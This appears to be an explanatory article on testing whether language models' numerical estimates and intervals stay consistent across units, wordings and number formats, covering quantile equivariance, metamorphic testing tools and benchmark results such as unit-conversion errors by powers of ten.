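# Do AI numerical estimates and uncertainty stay consistent across units, scales, wordings and languages?

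## What a consistent estimate requires

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions with a number, such as the distance between two cities, the price of a kilogram of rice, or the fuel a car burns. The person asking usually does not know the true value, so they cannot tell whether the answer is right. But they can ask for the same quantity in another unit and check whether the two answers agree after conversion.

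If a model says two cities are 1,000 kilometres apart in a straight line, it should answer about 621 when asked for the distance in miles, since a mile is 1.609 km. *SP 330*, a guide to the International System of Units from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), expresses the value of a quantity as a number multiplied by a unit, so the same speed can be written as 25 metres per second or 90 kilometres per hour. In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven openly available models for distances between cities in ten units of length, including the Chinese li, and for GDP per head in 112 currencies.

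The answer "1,000 km" is a *point estimate*, a single best guess. A fuller answer adds an *interval*, a lower and an upper bound said to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 800–1,300 km at 90%. These bounds are usually *quantiles*, values below which a stated share of the probability lies. Here 800 km is the 5% quantile, because the true distance has a 5% chance of being shorter, and 1,300 km is the 95% quantile. The 50% quantile is the *median*, and the true value is equally likely to be above or below it.

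A model's 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time, which can only be checked over many questions. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a model gives 90% intervals for 200 distances and only 120 of them contain the true distance, coverage is 60%. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove right, so this model is poorly calibrated.

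### Invariance and equivariance

When someone rewords a question without changing its meaning or its unit, the answer should stay the same. This property is *invariance*. When the unit changes, an unchanged number would be a mistake, and the right requirement is *equivariance*: the answer changes exactly as the restatement requires. In symbols, let q be the original question, q′ the same question in the new unit, f(q) the model's answer to q, and T the conversion from the old unit to the new. Equivariance then requires

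f(q′) = T(f(q)).

Software testers call a rule of this sort, which relates the answers to two inputs without mentioning the correct answer, a metamorphic relation.

The rule applies to the whole answer, including the interval. If the model's answer in kilometres is 1,000 with a 90% interval of 800–1,300, its answer in miles must be about 621 with a 90% interval of 497–808. All three distances change by the same factor, and the confidence level stays at 90%. If the model instead answers 621 miles with a 90% interval of 550–700, its best guesses match, so a test that compared only those would pass it. But the new interval converts to 885–1,127 km, which is about half the original width.

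Converting an interval to another unit does not change whether it contains the true value. If the cities are 1,200 km apart, 800–1,300 km contains the true distance and so does 497–808 miles. If a model's intervals follow the rule, its coverage is therefore the same in every unit, and a difference in coverage on the same questions proves that some of its intervals do not match. Equal coverage does not prove that they all match, because the model could miss on some questions in kilometres and on the same number of different questions in miles.

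An estimate can be checked for consistency only if both versions of the question ask for the same quantity. "The distance between New York and Los Angeles" could mean the straight line or the road. A model that reads it one way in kilometres and the other way in miles will seem to fail at conversion, when the fault is in the question. NIST similarly requires an adequate description of the quantity being measured before a result is stated. Units can be ambiguous too (a British gallon is larger than an American one), and currencies have no fixed conversion. For their GDP questions, Bui and colleagues used whichever monthly average exchange rate from 2021 was most favourable to the model.

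### Conversions that do more than multiply

Converting kilometres to miles takes a single multiplication, but converting degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit requires multiplying by 1.8 and then adding 32. An estimate of 20 °C with an interval of 15–25 °C becomes 68 °F with an interval of 59–77 °F. Both ends of the interval go through the full formula, but the margin of 5 degrees is only multiplied, so it becomes 9. Adding 32 to the margin as well would wrongly give 41 degrees.

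Some scales bend the numbers further. The Richter magnitude of an earthquake is a logarithm of the shaking's amplitude, so equal steps in magnitude are equal multiples of amplitude. Quantiles still carry over. Arellano (2009), in *Quantile methods*, a set of statistics class notes, gives the rule: for any conversion g that never reverses the order of values, the quantile of the converted quantity is the converted quantile, or

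Qτ[g(Y)] = g(Qτ[Y]),

where Y is the uncertain quantity and τ is the share of probability below the quantile. The proof is short. If Y has probability τ of being at or below some value, then g(Y) has probability τ of being at or below the converted value, since an order-preserving conversion puts the same cases on the same side of the line. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the matching fact for a finite list of numbers, and this is the version a tester needs when summarising ten answers to one repeated question.

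*Quantiles Equivariance* (Hosseini, 2010) shows that the rule can fail when the conversion jumps from one value to another. Ordinary unit conversions do not jump, but rounding does. The rule can also fail for the usual median of an even-sized list, which averages the two middle values. For ten earthquakes, the median amplitude computed directly is 179,352, but converting the median magnitude to an amplitude gives 178,692. The gap is under half a percent, and it arises because averaging the two middle values takes their mean, which does not follow the rule. An odd number of repeated answers avoids this problem.

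Other conversions reverse the order of values. Americans state fuel economy in miles per gallon, while most other countries state fuel consumption in litres per 100 km. Dividing 235.215 by either figure gives the other, according to NIST's *Guide to the SI, Appendix B*. A 90% interval of 20–40 miles per gallon therefore becomes 5.9–11.8 litres per 100 km, and the lower bound, 20, becomes the upper bound, 11.8. Hosseini proves that any continuous decreasing conversion turns the p quantile into the 1 − p quantile. The median stays the median because p and 1 − p are both 0.5.

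Converting a mean to another unit, however, does not always give the mean in that unit. Suppose a car is equally likely to get 20 or 40 miles per gallon. The mean is 30, which converts to 7.84 litres per 100 km. But 20 and 40 miles per gallon are 11.76 and 5.88 litres per 100 km, and the mean of those is 8.82. Both calculations are correct, so a forecaster who held one fixed opinion about the car and always reported the mean would answer 30 in miles per gallon and 8.82 in litres per 100 km. After conversion, those answers would differ by 12.5%.

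| Conversion | Example | Median and interval ends | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a fixed factor | Kilometres to miles | Carry over | Carries over |
| Multiply, then add | Celsius to Fahrenheit | Carry over | Carries over |
| Increasing curve | Shaking amplitude to Richter magnitude | Carry over | Generally does not |
| Reciprocal | Miles per gallon to litres per 100 km | Carry over, with the ends swapped | Generally does not |

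A fair test therefore has to specify which summary of the distribution the model should report. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that a request for a "best prediction" is too vague to evaluate, because one forecaster may report the mean, another the median and a third the single most likely value. Each is best by some standard. The mean, for example, minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, the best forecast is the true mean under squared error, 0.455 times the mean under absolute error, and 2.366 times the mean under an error measured relative to the forecast, a fivefold range from one distribution. The problem is mild for distances and weights, because converting their units is plain multiplication. Any of these summaries then carries over, provided the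 model reports the same one each time. For reciprocals and logarithms, the test should specify the median.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose the model answers 1,000 km to one question and 900 miles to the other. The second answer is 1,448 km, so the two differ by a factor of r = 1.45. Whatever the true distance is, at least one answer must be wrong by a factor of at least √r, or about 1.20.

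Call the smaller answer a, the larger b and the unknown true value t, all positive and in the same unit. To get from a to b one can go by way of t:

b/a = (t/a) × (b/t) = r.

The two fractions on the right multiply to r, so at least one of them is √r or more. This means that either the true value is at least √r times the smaller answer, or the larger answer is at least √r times the true value. (If t lies outside the range from a to b, the farther answer is wrong by a factor of more than r.) For 1,000 km and 900 miles, √r is 1.20, so at least one answer is off by a factor of at least 1.20. As a percentage of the true value, the minimum error is (r − 1)/(r + 1), or 18%.

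This is the minimum error. Both answers could be off by much more than 20%, and the calculation doesn't show which is worse. The minimum also grows slowly, so a tenfold disagreement guarantees only that at least one answer is off by a factor of 3.2 or more. With answers in five or six units, the minimum depends only on the largest and smallest once converted to a common unit. Temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit have to be compared by differences instead of ratios, because the zero points of those scales are arbitrary. If one answer is 10 °C and the other is 68 °F (20 °C), at least one is off by 5 °C or more.

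Interval estimates can also be inconsistent. Suppose a model gives 90% intervals of 500–700 km and 600–800 miles (966–1,287 km) for the same distance. The ranges do not overlap, so they cannot both contain the true distance. They also violate coherence, the requirement that one probability distribution could produce all the stated probabilities, because they assign a total probability of 180% to two separate ranges.

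Intervals that fail to overlap can show bad calibration, but only over many questions, because even well-calibrated 90% intervals miss the true value one time in ten. Suppose a model gives 90% intervals for 100 distances in kilometres and again in miles, and 30 of the pairs fail to overlap. At least one interval in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 intervals miss the true value and coverage over the two units is at most 85%. This can be calculated without knowing the true distances. In general, if a share d of the pairs fails to overlap, average coverage cannot exceed 1 − d/2, so it must be below 90% once d passes 20%.

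Intervals that overlap may still disagree badly, as with the halved interval above. To catch this, a tester has to convert the intervals to the same unit and compare their endpoints.

### Rounding, repeated runs and rewording

Even when one answer is proven wrong, the change of unit may not have caused the error. The most harmless alternative explanation is rounding. NIST gives the example of a length of 36 feet, which could stand for anything from 35.5 to 36.5 feet, a possible rounding error of 1.4% either way. The exact conversion is 10.9728 m. Rounding that to 11 m would raise the possible error to 4.5%, so NIST recommends 11.0 m.

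The same reasoning gives a tolerance for testing models. If 1,000 km is rounded to the nearest hundred, it stands for 950–1,050 km. An answer of 600 miles, rounded the same way, stands for 550–650 miles, or 885–1,046 km. The two ranges overlap, so rounding alone can explain the 3.6% gap between the printed figures. Rounding can't explain the answer of 900 miles, which stands for at least 850 miles, or 1,368 km, and that is still 1.30 times the most that "1,000 km" could mean.

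A second alternative is that the model would have given a different number even if asked the same question again. A language model writes one token (roughly a short word or part of one) at a time, normally drawing each at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the likeliest token. On most services, repeated answers can still differ at temperature 0, although the setting should make them identical. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reported 80 different texts from sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

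The texts differed because the server was also handling other users' requests. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can produce a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token ranks highest. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts came out the same, but generating them took longer. In the first experiment, the texts were all identical for the first 102 tokens, so a bare number might repeat quite reliably at temperature 0, but a number at the end of a long chain of written reasoning might repeat less reliably.

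How much this matters depends on the size of the effect being tested. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which repeated tests of AI agents ten times with identical settings, reports that a gain of three percentage points on a single run could be due to chance alone. Similar arithmetic applies to estimates. If a model's answers to the same question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10%, two runs will differ by about 11% on average, even when the unit stays the same.

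So the control is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this with models that watch a robot at work and score its progress on an instruction. Ten identical calls on each of 300 cases gave scores with an average standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. Chance could therefore explain only a small part of the variation across paraphrases.

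In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 "judges", language models that grade other models' output. They gave each judge each item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one, with the identical repeats as a control. They measured the effect of rewording as the agreement between the two wordings minus the judge's agreement with itself on identical wording. A judge that already contradicts itself on identical prompts has little agreement left to lose, so its inconsistency can make it look unaffected by rewording. They therefore draw no conclusion where a judge's agreement with itself falls below 0.90. The same design applies directly to units, with each question asked twice in kilometres and twice in miles. A "no difference" result should be treated with caution if the model's answers in kilometres already range from 500 to 2,000.

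Repeated runs alone are not enough, because replacing "kilometres" with "miles" also changes the wording, and models change their answers in response to rewording that doesn't alter the meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they merely paraphrased a sentence, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first alone doesn't show gender bias. In a separate test, on guessing occupations from biographies, they still found a clear gender bias after allowing for paraphrase. A test of units should therefore include, alongside the repeated runs, a reworded question that keeps the original unit and changes about as much of the text as the unit swap does.

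These controls don't weaken the √r bound. If the answers are 1,000 km and 900 miles, at least one of them is off by a factor of at least 1.2, whether the difference comes from the unit, the wording or random variation between samples. The controls only establish which of these caused the difference.

### Consistent and still wrong

The bound gives only a minimum error. When two answers agree, r and √r are both 1, so the guaranteed error is zero, but the actual error could be any size. A model that puts the two cities 5,000 km apart and also 3,107 miles apart is perfectly equivariant, even if the true distance is 1,000 km and both answers are wrong by a factor of five. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept the same consequence in their own measure, which gives the full score of 1.0 to a judge that is wrong on every item in the same way under both wordings.

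Intervals can also pass a consistency test without being useful. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart along the surface, so a model could give an interval of 0 to 20,100 km for every pair of cities, and 0 to 12,490 miles when asked in miles. Those intervals match after conversion and always contain the true distance, but they are useless. They are also badly calibrated as 90% intervals, which should contain the true value about 90% of the time.

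A developer could guarantee agreement between units without improving a single estimate, by having the model always work out its answer in kilometres and use a calculator to convert it to miles. Any error in the kilometre answer would carry over into the answer in miles.

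## Metamorphic testing of language models

Grading a model's answers requires an answer key, and nobody has one for most of the questions people ask chatbots. Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed, with programs whose output is too laborious to check by hand. They call a means of distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones an *oracle*, and the lack of one the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for an oracle by running a program on two or more related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as a correct program's would be.

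### From shortest routes to language models

Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Testers usually ignored tests once a program had passed them, and the report proposed using them to build new tests. Suppose a program returns a shortest route from c to a in a road network, with length 34 and running through b. This answer is hard to confirm in a large network. But the shortest route from a to c must also have length 34 if every road runs both ways, and the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to 34. In the report's example, these follow-up tests expose an error in the code.

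Testers can use even a correct answer to find a bug. Another program in the report searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly finds 25 in sixth place. If a tester then searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, the program should find them in fifth and seventh place. It finds neither, because it skips an entry whenever it moves to the right.

Researchers applied metamorphic testing to language much later. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni searched the literature up to June 2024 and found no paper before 2018 that stated such rules for a system working with text. *METAL* (2023), by Hyun, Guo and Babar, presented an early framework for language models. The framework altered texts in 13 ways, from swapping letters to replacing words with synonyms, and tested Google's PaLM, ChatGPT and Meta's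 Llama 2 on six tasks, including summarising and judging sentiment.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, divides metamorphic testing into four steps. The tester picks a *source input*, which can be any question, with or without a known answer. A *transformation* turns it into a *follow-up input*. The model answers both. The tester then checks whether the two answers satisfy the *metamorphic relation*, the rule for how they must be related, and counts a violation as a failure.

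*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) presents a free tool for running such tests and gives an example. The source input was a sentence stating that glaciers form in an area called a cirque, followed by a question about which geological features glaciers form. OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use only that sentence and to write "unknown" if it could not answer, and it wrote "unknown". When the follow-up input added some extra spaces to the same text, GPT-4o answered "cirque". Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct, since the sentence mentions only glaciers forming in cirques. The test works whichever answer is right, because a few extra spaces cannot justify a different answer, so it would still hold if a geologist objected that glaciers carve cirques too, as one might.

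LLMorph takes a model, a list of unlabelled texts, a task instruction and a choice of relations. It makes two or three model calls per text and returns a file showing which pairs of answers broke a relation. A user can add a relation by writing one function to transform the input and another to compare the outputs.

### A relation for units

To apply the equivariance rule to a real model's answers, the tester has to add a tolerance. Let q ask for a distance in kilometres, let a be the model's answer, and let b be its answer in miles multiplied by 1.609344. The relation is then:

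If q′ asks for the same distance as q, but in miles, then max(a, b) / min(a, b) ≤ 1 + ε.

Here ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.05, the answers 1,000 km and 600 miles pass because their ratio is 1.036. The answers 1,000 km and 900 miles fail because their ratio is 1.448. By the √r bound, any failure at this tolerance proves that at least one answer is off by 2.4% or more.

The same tolerance applies to each bound of an interval. The interval that shrank from 800–1,300 km to 885–1,127 km fails at both bounds, with ratios of 1.11 for the lower and 1.15 for the upper.

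The tolerance has to allow for the model's variation between identical runs. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 10%, a tolerance of 5% would flag about 73% of pairs even when the unit stayed the same. Limiting these false alarms to 5% of pairs requires a tolerance of about 32%, and a failure then means that at least one answer is off by roughly 14% or more. The noisier the model, the larger a contradiction must be for the test to detect it. Comparing the medians of several answers in each unit reduces the noise and allows a tighter tolerance.

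Neither METAL nor LLMorph was designed to test changes of unit, which should change the output by a known factor. METAL's basic template requires the same output for the original and the altered text, and another template requires a different one. LLMorph can compare numbers, but by default it treats them as equal if they lie within 0.1 of each other. That tolerance may suit a sentiment score, but it is far too strict for distances, because 621 miles converts to 999.4 km and would fail against 1,000. It is also far too loose for small quantities, since it would accept 0.02 kg and 0.1 kg as the same weight.

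### What half a million tests found

Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 distinct relations from 44 of them. At least four concern numbers. Two replace numbers in a text with other numbers, and the other two change a number's magnitude or precision for multiple-choice questions. All four test invariance, meaning that the answer must stay the same apart from any number the tester replaced. None of them checks whether an estimate changes by the right factor.

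The researchers implemented 36 of the 191 relations, but none of the four. They applied the 36 to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. The models, all old by late-2026 standards, were GPT-4 (the November 2023 version), Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model built on Mixtral.

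Across 561,267 tests, the answers broke the relation 18% of the time on average. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes at 21%. The rate varied more by task than by model, from 12% for questions about a passage to 32% for naming relationships.

Failure rates varied even more between rules, from almost 0% to 80%. The rule with the 80% failure rate is also one of the closest to equivariance, since it requires the answer to change in a particular way. It swaps two names in a one-way relationship, so if the first answer is "parent", the second should be "child". Cho and colleagues list it among the rules that combine many failures with few false alarms. This is only one rule on one task, but it gives some reason to expect that models fail more often when the answer should change in a particular way than when it should stay the same.

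Metamorphic tests do not need answer keys, but the datasets included them, so the researchers could compare metamorphic testing with checking answers against the key. The table gives approximate shares of all tests.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in 37% of tests, and nearly three quarters of those wrong answers (27% of all tests) passed the relation check. A model that gets a question wrong tends to get the altered version wrong in the same way. The check also found failures that the answer key missed in 11% of tests, where the original answer was right but the relation failed, probably because the model got the follow-up wrong.

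### False alarms

A broken relation does not always mean the model made a mistake. Cho and colleagues read more than 900 of the reported failures, three for each combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62% genuine and 38% false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The true failure rate cannot be calculated as 62% of the reported 18%, because the sample gave rare failures as much weight as common ones.

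The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. One relation introduces spelling mistakes, which should not change the answer, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Most of the remaining false alarms came from the comparison of answers. LLMorph compares the meaning of two free-text answers by converting each to a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. This method often failed to match "unknown" with other ways of declining to answer, which accounted for 31% of the false alarms on questions about a passage. When the task was to name relationships, 24% of the false alarms occurred because two different answers were both right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another produced no false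 alarms of this kind, because the model had to choose one of three fixed labels.

To check whether failures were due to chance, the researchers ran 99,099 failing tests nine more times each. Of these, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed in all ten. The researchers conclude that random variation is not a major concern. That seems optimistic, since 38% failed in at most five runs, and they did not re-run the tests that had passed.

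Repeating tests also does not reliably screen out false alarms caused by faulty rewrites. Of these false alarms, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of genuine failures, because a rewrite that changes a question's meaning should change the answer every time. Keeping only the most repeatable failures would therefore keep many false alarms.

### Choosing relations, and what the field lacks

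Each added relation requires more model calls. Asking for each distance in ten units, for example, takes ten times as many calls as asking in one. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (Hyun, Ali and Babar, 2025) treats choosing relations as an optimisation problem. Its program tries groups of relations, alone and in combination, to find those that reveal the most failures with the fewest tokens. On Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, the most effective alterations were replacing characters with similar-looking ones and replacing words with synonyms that fit the context.

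Their method also discounts failures where the rewrite may have changed the meaning, by multiplying the failure rate by a score for how similar the two texts are. In their illustration, a light alteration with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while a garbled text with a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07. This makes sense for typing errors but would probably work badly for quantities, because "10 km" looks much more like "10 miles" than like "6.2 miles", which is about the same distance.

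Zheng and colleagues list the validity of relations first among the open problems in their survey. A relation that is too weak misses failures, and one that is too strong raises false alarms. In their example of a valid relation, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should leave the label "positive" unchanged. But a relation that is valid for three labels can be wrong for a numerical score. Cho and colleagues point out that a similar change, from "great" to "superb", may legitimately raise a sentiment score.

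The survey also finds that many studies run each test once or only a few times, which is too few to separate a defect from chance. One exception it describes is AgentAssay, which tests AI agents and can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". Researchers often don't report the model version, the exact prompt or the number of runs, and they have no shared measures or public collection of validated relations. Most tests cover single questions, although many products now combine a model with search, memory and other tools. Cost is another obstacle, especially when tests need repeated runs or human review.

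Zheng and colleagues also warn that a model may have seen the test questions during training, which inflates its score. This is less of a threat to tests of consistency across units. If a model has memorised a famous distance in miles but has to guess it in kilometres, a mismatch between the two answers is the inconsistency the tester is looking for.

### Converting a whole column

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that takes questions about spreadsheets and other tables, alters the table in one of 19 ways, and asks the question again. Twelve of the alterations leave the correct answer unchanged, including one that converts a column of numbers to another unit.

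Suppose a table lists three parcels weighing 3.2, 4.8 and 7.5 kg, and the question is how many weigh more than 5 kg. The altered table lists 3,200, 4,800 and 7,500 under the heading "grams". The correct answer is still one, but a model that ignores the heading and compares the new figures with 5 will answer three.

This alteration can be used only if the column states its original unit and an exact factor links that unit to the new one, as with kilograms and grams or seconds and minutes. This rules out currencies. Every value in the column must be converted, the label must change to match, and the question must stay unchanged. Rounding must not reorder the values or push one across a threshold, and converting back must restore the original figures.

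The unit must also affect the answer. The rules exclude questions such as what share of the total weight the heaviest parcel accounts for, because the factor of 1,000 cancels out and a model could ignore the heading and still answer correctly. The program that makes each altered table must describe a plausible misreading and show that it leads to a different result. A second model then works out the answer without seeing how the first one made the table, and human experts vote on whether the test is valid.

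Shi and colleagues measured how often a model failed a question after an alteration, having answered it correctly on the original table. The average rate across two datasets and all the answer-preserving alterations was 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, the best of eight models, 13.2% for GPT-5.5 and 37.0% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model. These rates include some ordinary variation between runs, because every later failure counts, even one that the alteration didn't cause.

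The benchmark's results show very little about units. Only 15 of its 2,340 altered tables use the unit conversion, perhaps because so few questions meet the rules. The study found that other alterations were the most harmful, above all adding rows marked as summaries or samples, which models wrongly included in their calculations. Even a perfect score on the 15 converted tables would be weak evidence, because a model that fails 18% of the time would still pass all 15 about once in twenty attempts. The models could also run Python code on figures from the table, so the test measures whether a model reads unit labels, which is a different skill from estimating an unknown distance consistently.

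Another part of the benchmark suggests that models would rarely notice a mix-up of units on their own. When Shi and colleagues planted contradictory values or gave two different columns the same heading, so that the question no longer had a single answer, the eight models' average score for declining to answer was 0.46%, compared with 16.49% when the necessary data were missing.

### Does changing the unit change the question?

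The main objection to metamorphic testing is that the transformation may change the question's meaning, in which case a different answer is not an error. Cho and colleagues found false alarms showing that this is a serious problem for paraphrases, synonyms and spelling mistakes.

Conversions between fixed units largely avoid the problem of false alarms. A mile is exactly 1.609344 km, so 100 miles and 160.9344 km are the same length, which anyone can check by converting back. Cho and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a program that squares numbers. It must give the same result for x and −x, and because both the change and the comparison are exact, a correct program never causes a false alarm. A language model's estimates do need a tolerance, but the tester can set it in advance and does not need another model to judge whether two answers mean the same. Unit conversions therefore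 remove the two main causes of false alarms in their study, faulty rewrites and faulty comparisons of meaning. Researchers have used the same advantage in tests of arithmetic word problems and probability forecasts, where the rules are also mathematical.

Converting units exactly does not fix a question that was already ambiguous, and it can make the wording unnatural. "A 5-mile run" becomes "an 8.04672-kilometre run", and the unusual precision might itself affect the answer. "An 8-kilometre run" sounds natural but is 0.6% shorter, a difference the tester can add to the tolerance.

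The remaining risk is that the scoring program misreads the model's reply. A model asked for a distance in miles may write "1,000 km (621 miles)", and a program that extracts the first number will report a false contradiction. Asking for a bare number in a named unit prevents most such errors, and checking a sample of the pairs flagged as contradictory by hand would show how many remain.

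## Word problems restated in other units and number formats

Word problems are a good first test of real models because each problem includes all the numbers and has one exact answer. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (September 2026) turned 3,600 word problems into 8,600 prompts and gave them to five systems built from openly available models. A program computes each answer as an exact fraction, so rounding can't cause or hide a disagreement. It then writes the same problem in several equivalent ways.

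In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards, each 3.3 metres long, and the task is to find their total length in metres, which is 36.3. The problem comes from a template, a fixed text into which the program inserts different numbers. This template allows three kinds of restatement, and other templates allow two more kinds.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 boards, each 3.3 metres long |
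| Converted unit | 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long |
| Fraction | 11 boards, each 33/10 metres long |
| Number word | Eleven boards, each 3.3 metres long |
| Percentage (another template) | 25% instead of 0.25 |
| Scientific notation (another template) | 8.23 × 10³ instead of 8230 |

The restatements change only the given quantities. The question still asks for metres when the boards are in centimetres, so the correct answer is 36.3 in every version of the board problem. The restatements therefore test whether a model's answer stays the same, although the model has to convert units correctly to pass. No problem has all five restatements, and the average problem has 2.4 versions, including the standard one.

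Atta-Duncan scores each problem in two ways. The first score counts a problem if the model answers every version correctly. The second counts it if the scoring program can read all the answers and they are equal, whether right or wrong. The second score minus the first is the share of problems where the model gives the same wrong answer to every version.

### What changed when the numbers were rewritten

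The models were Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, and Mistral Small 4 from Mistral. The fifth system was a second copy of Qwen3.5-9B that stored its internal numbers more precisely, in about 8 bits each instead of 4. Atta-Duncan turned off reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, for every system except GPT-OSS, which cannot run without reasoning and used its low setting.

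| System | Correct on standard version | Correct on every version | Same on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 84.8% | 85.1% |

Five systems scored almost perfectly on the standard version alone, but Mistral failed on about one problem in seven when the restatements were included. The scores with restatements are still fairly lenient, because most problems have only two or three versions and each extra version is another chance to fail.

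The two right-hand columns are almost equal, so a model that gave the same answer to every version of a problem was nearly always right. Mistral had the highest share of problems with the same wrong answer on every version, at 0.3%. Consistency was probably a better sign of correctness here than in Cho and colleagues' tests because the models made few errors on the standard version, and an arithmetic slip is unlikely to produce the same wrong number twice.

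The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each restatement, comparing the same 1,000 problems in both forms. A negative figure means accuracy rose.

| System | Converted unit | Fraction | Scientific notation | Percentage | Number word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.3 | 7.2 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | −0.4 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | −0.2 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
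| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 28.1 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The comparison has to use the same problems in both forms. Mistral solved 91.4% of the problems with percentages and 91.6% of the same problems with decimals, so its errors on the percentage versions don't indicate a particular weakness with percentages. Number words caused almost no trouble, but the benchmark used only those from "two" to "twelve".

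Random variation between runs cannot explain Mistral's 28-point drop. Mistral solved 288 problems only in the standard unit and 7 only in the converted one, whereas chance alone would have produced similar numbers of each. Atta-Duncan ran the systems at temperature 0, sent one request at a time, and repeated ten prompts on each system. The only answer that changed was one of Mistral's, from 33.79 to 33.7925, but ten prompts are too few to measure variation between runs well.

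### Errors by exact powers of ten

Mistral answered 98.0% of the 1,000 original problems correctly, but only 69.9% of the converted versions. Of its 301 wrong answers to the converted versions, 265 differed from the correct answer by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. In one problem, with boards 330 centimetres long, Mistral correctly multiplied 11 by 330 to get 3,630 centimetres, but gave its final answer as 3,630 metres.

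Nearly all these errors came from two of the four templates that used converted units.

| Template | Operation | Correct with converted units | Power-of-ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Volume | Addition | 98.0% of 200 | 0 |
| Difference Distance | Subtraction | 93.5% of 200 | 12 |
| Repeated Length | Multiplication | 44.3% of 300 | 158 |
| Fraction of Capacity | Multiplication | 61.0% of 300 | 95 |

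Not knowing the conversion factors is unlikely to explain the errors, at least for volumes. The benchmark's only volume conversion is between litres and millilitres, and Mistral handled it almost perfectly when adding volumes but often failed when taking a fraction of a volume.

The board problem suggests that Mistral did the arithmetic in the smaller unit and then skipped the conversion. Skipped conversions can't explain all the errors, because the benchmark's conversions divide by 100 or 1,000, and 96 of the 265 errors were off by a factor of 10. A misplaced decimal point could explain those.

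Both bad templates involve multiplication, but they also differ from the others in wording and numbers, so the experiment does not show that multiplication was the cause. Mistral's short replies may also have contributed. Its median reply to a problem with converted units was 11 tokens, about the same as for the standard version, while the Qwen systems' medians ranged from 168 to 205. This left Mistral little room to write out a conversion. Atta-Duncan draws no conclusion about what happened inside the model, which would take experiments on its internal workings.

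### When the scoring program is wrong

The largest drop in Atta-Duncan's raw results came mostly from the program that read the models' answers, rather than from arithmetic errors. Each prompt told the model to finish with a line containing the word "FINAL", a number and a unit. The program accepted whole numbers, decimals, fractions and the computer notation 1.494e4, but rejected the usual form, 1.494 × 10⁴, a restriction the prompt did not mention. When a problem used scientific notation, the models often did too, and the program counted those answers as failures. Measured this way, accuracy on these problems was between 0.5% and 34.7%.

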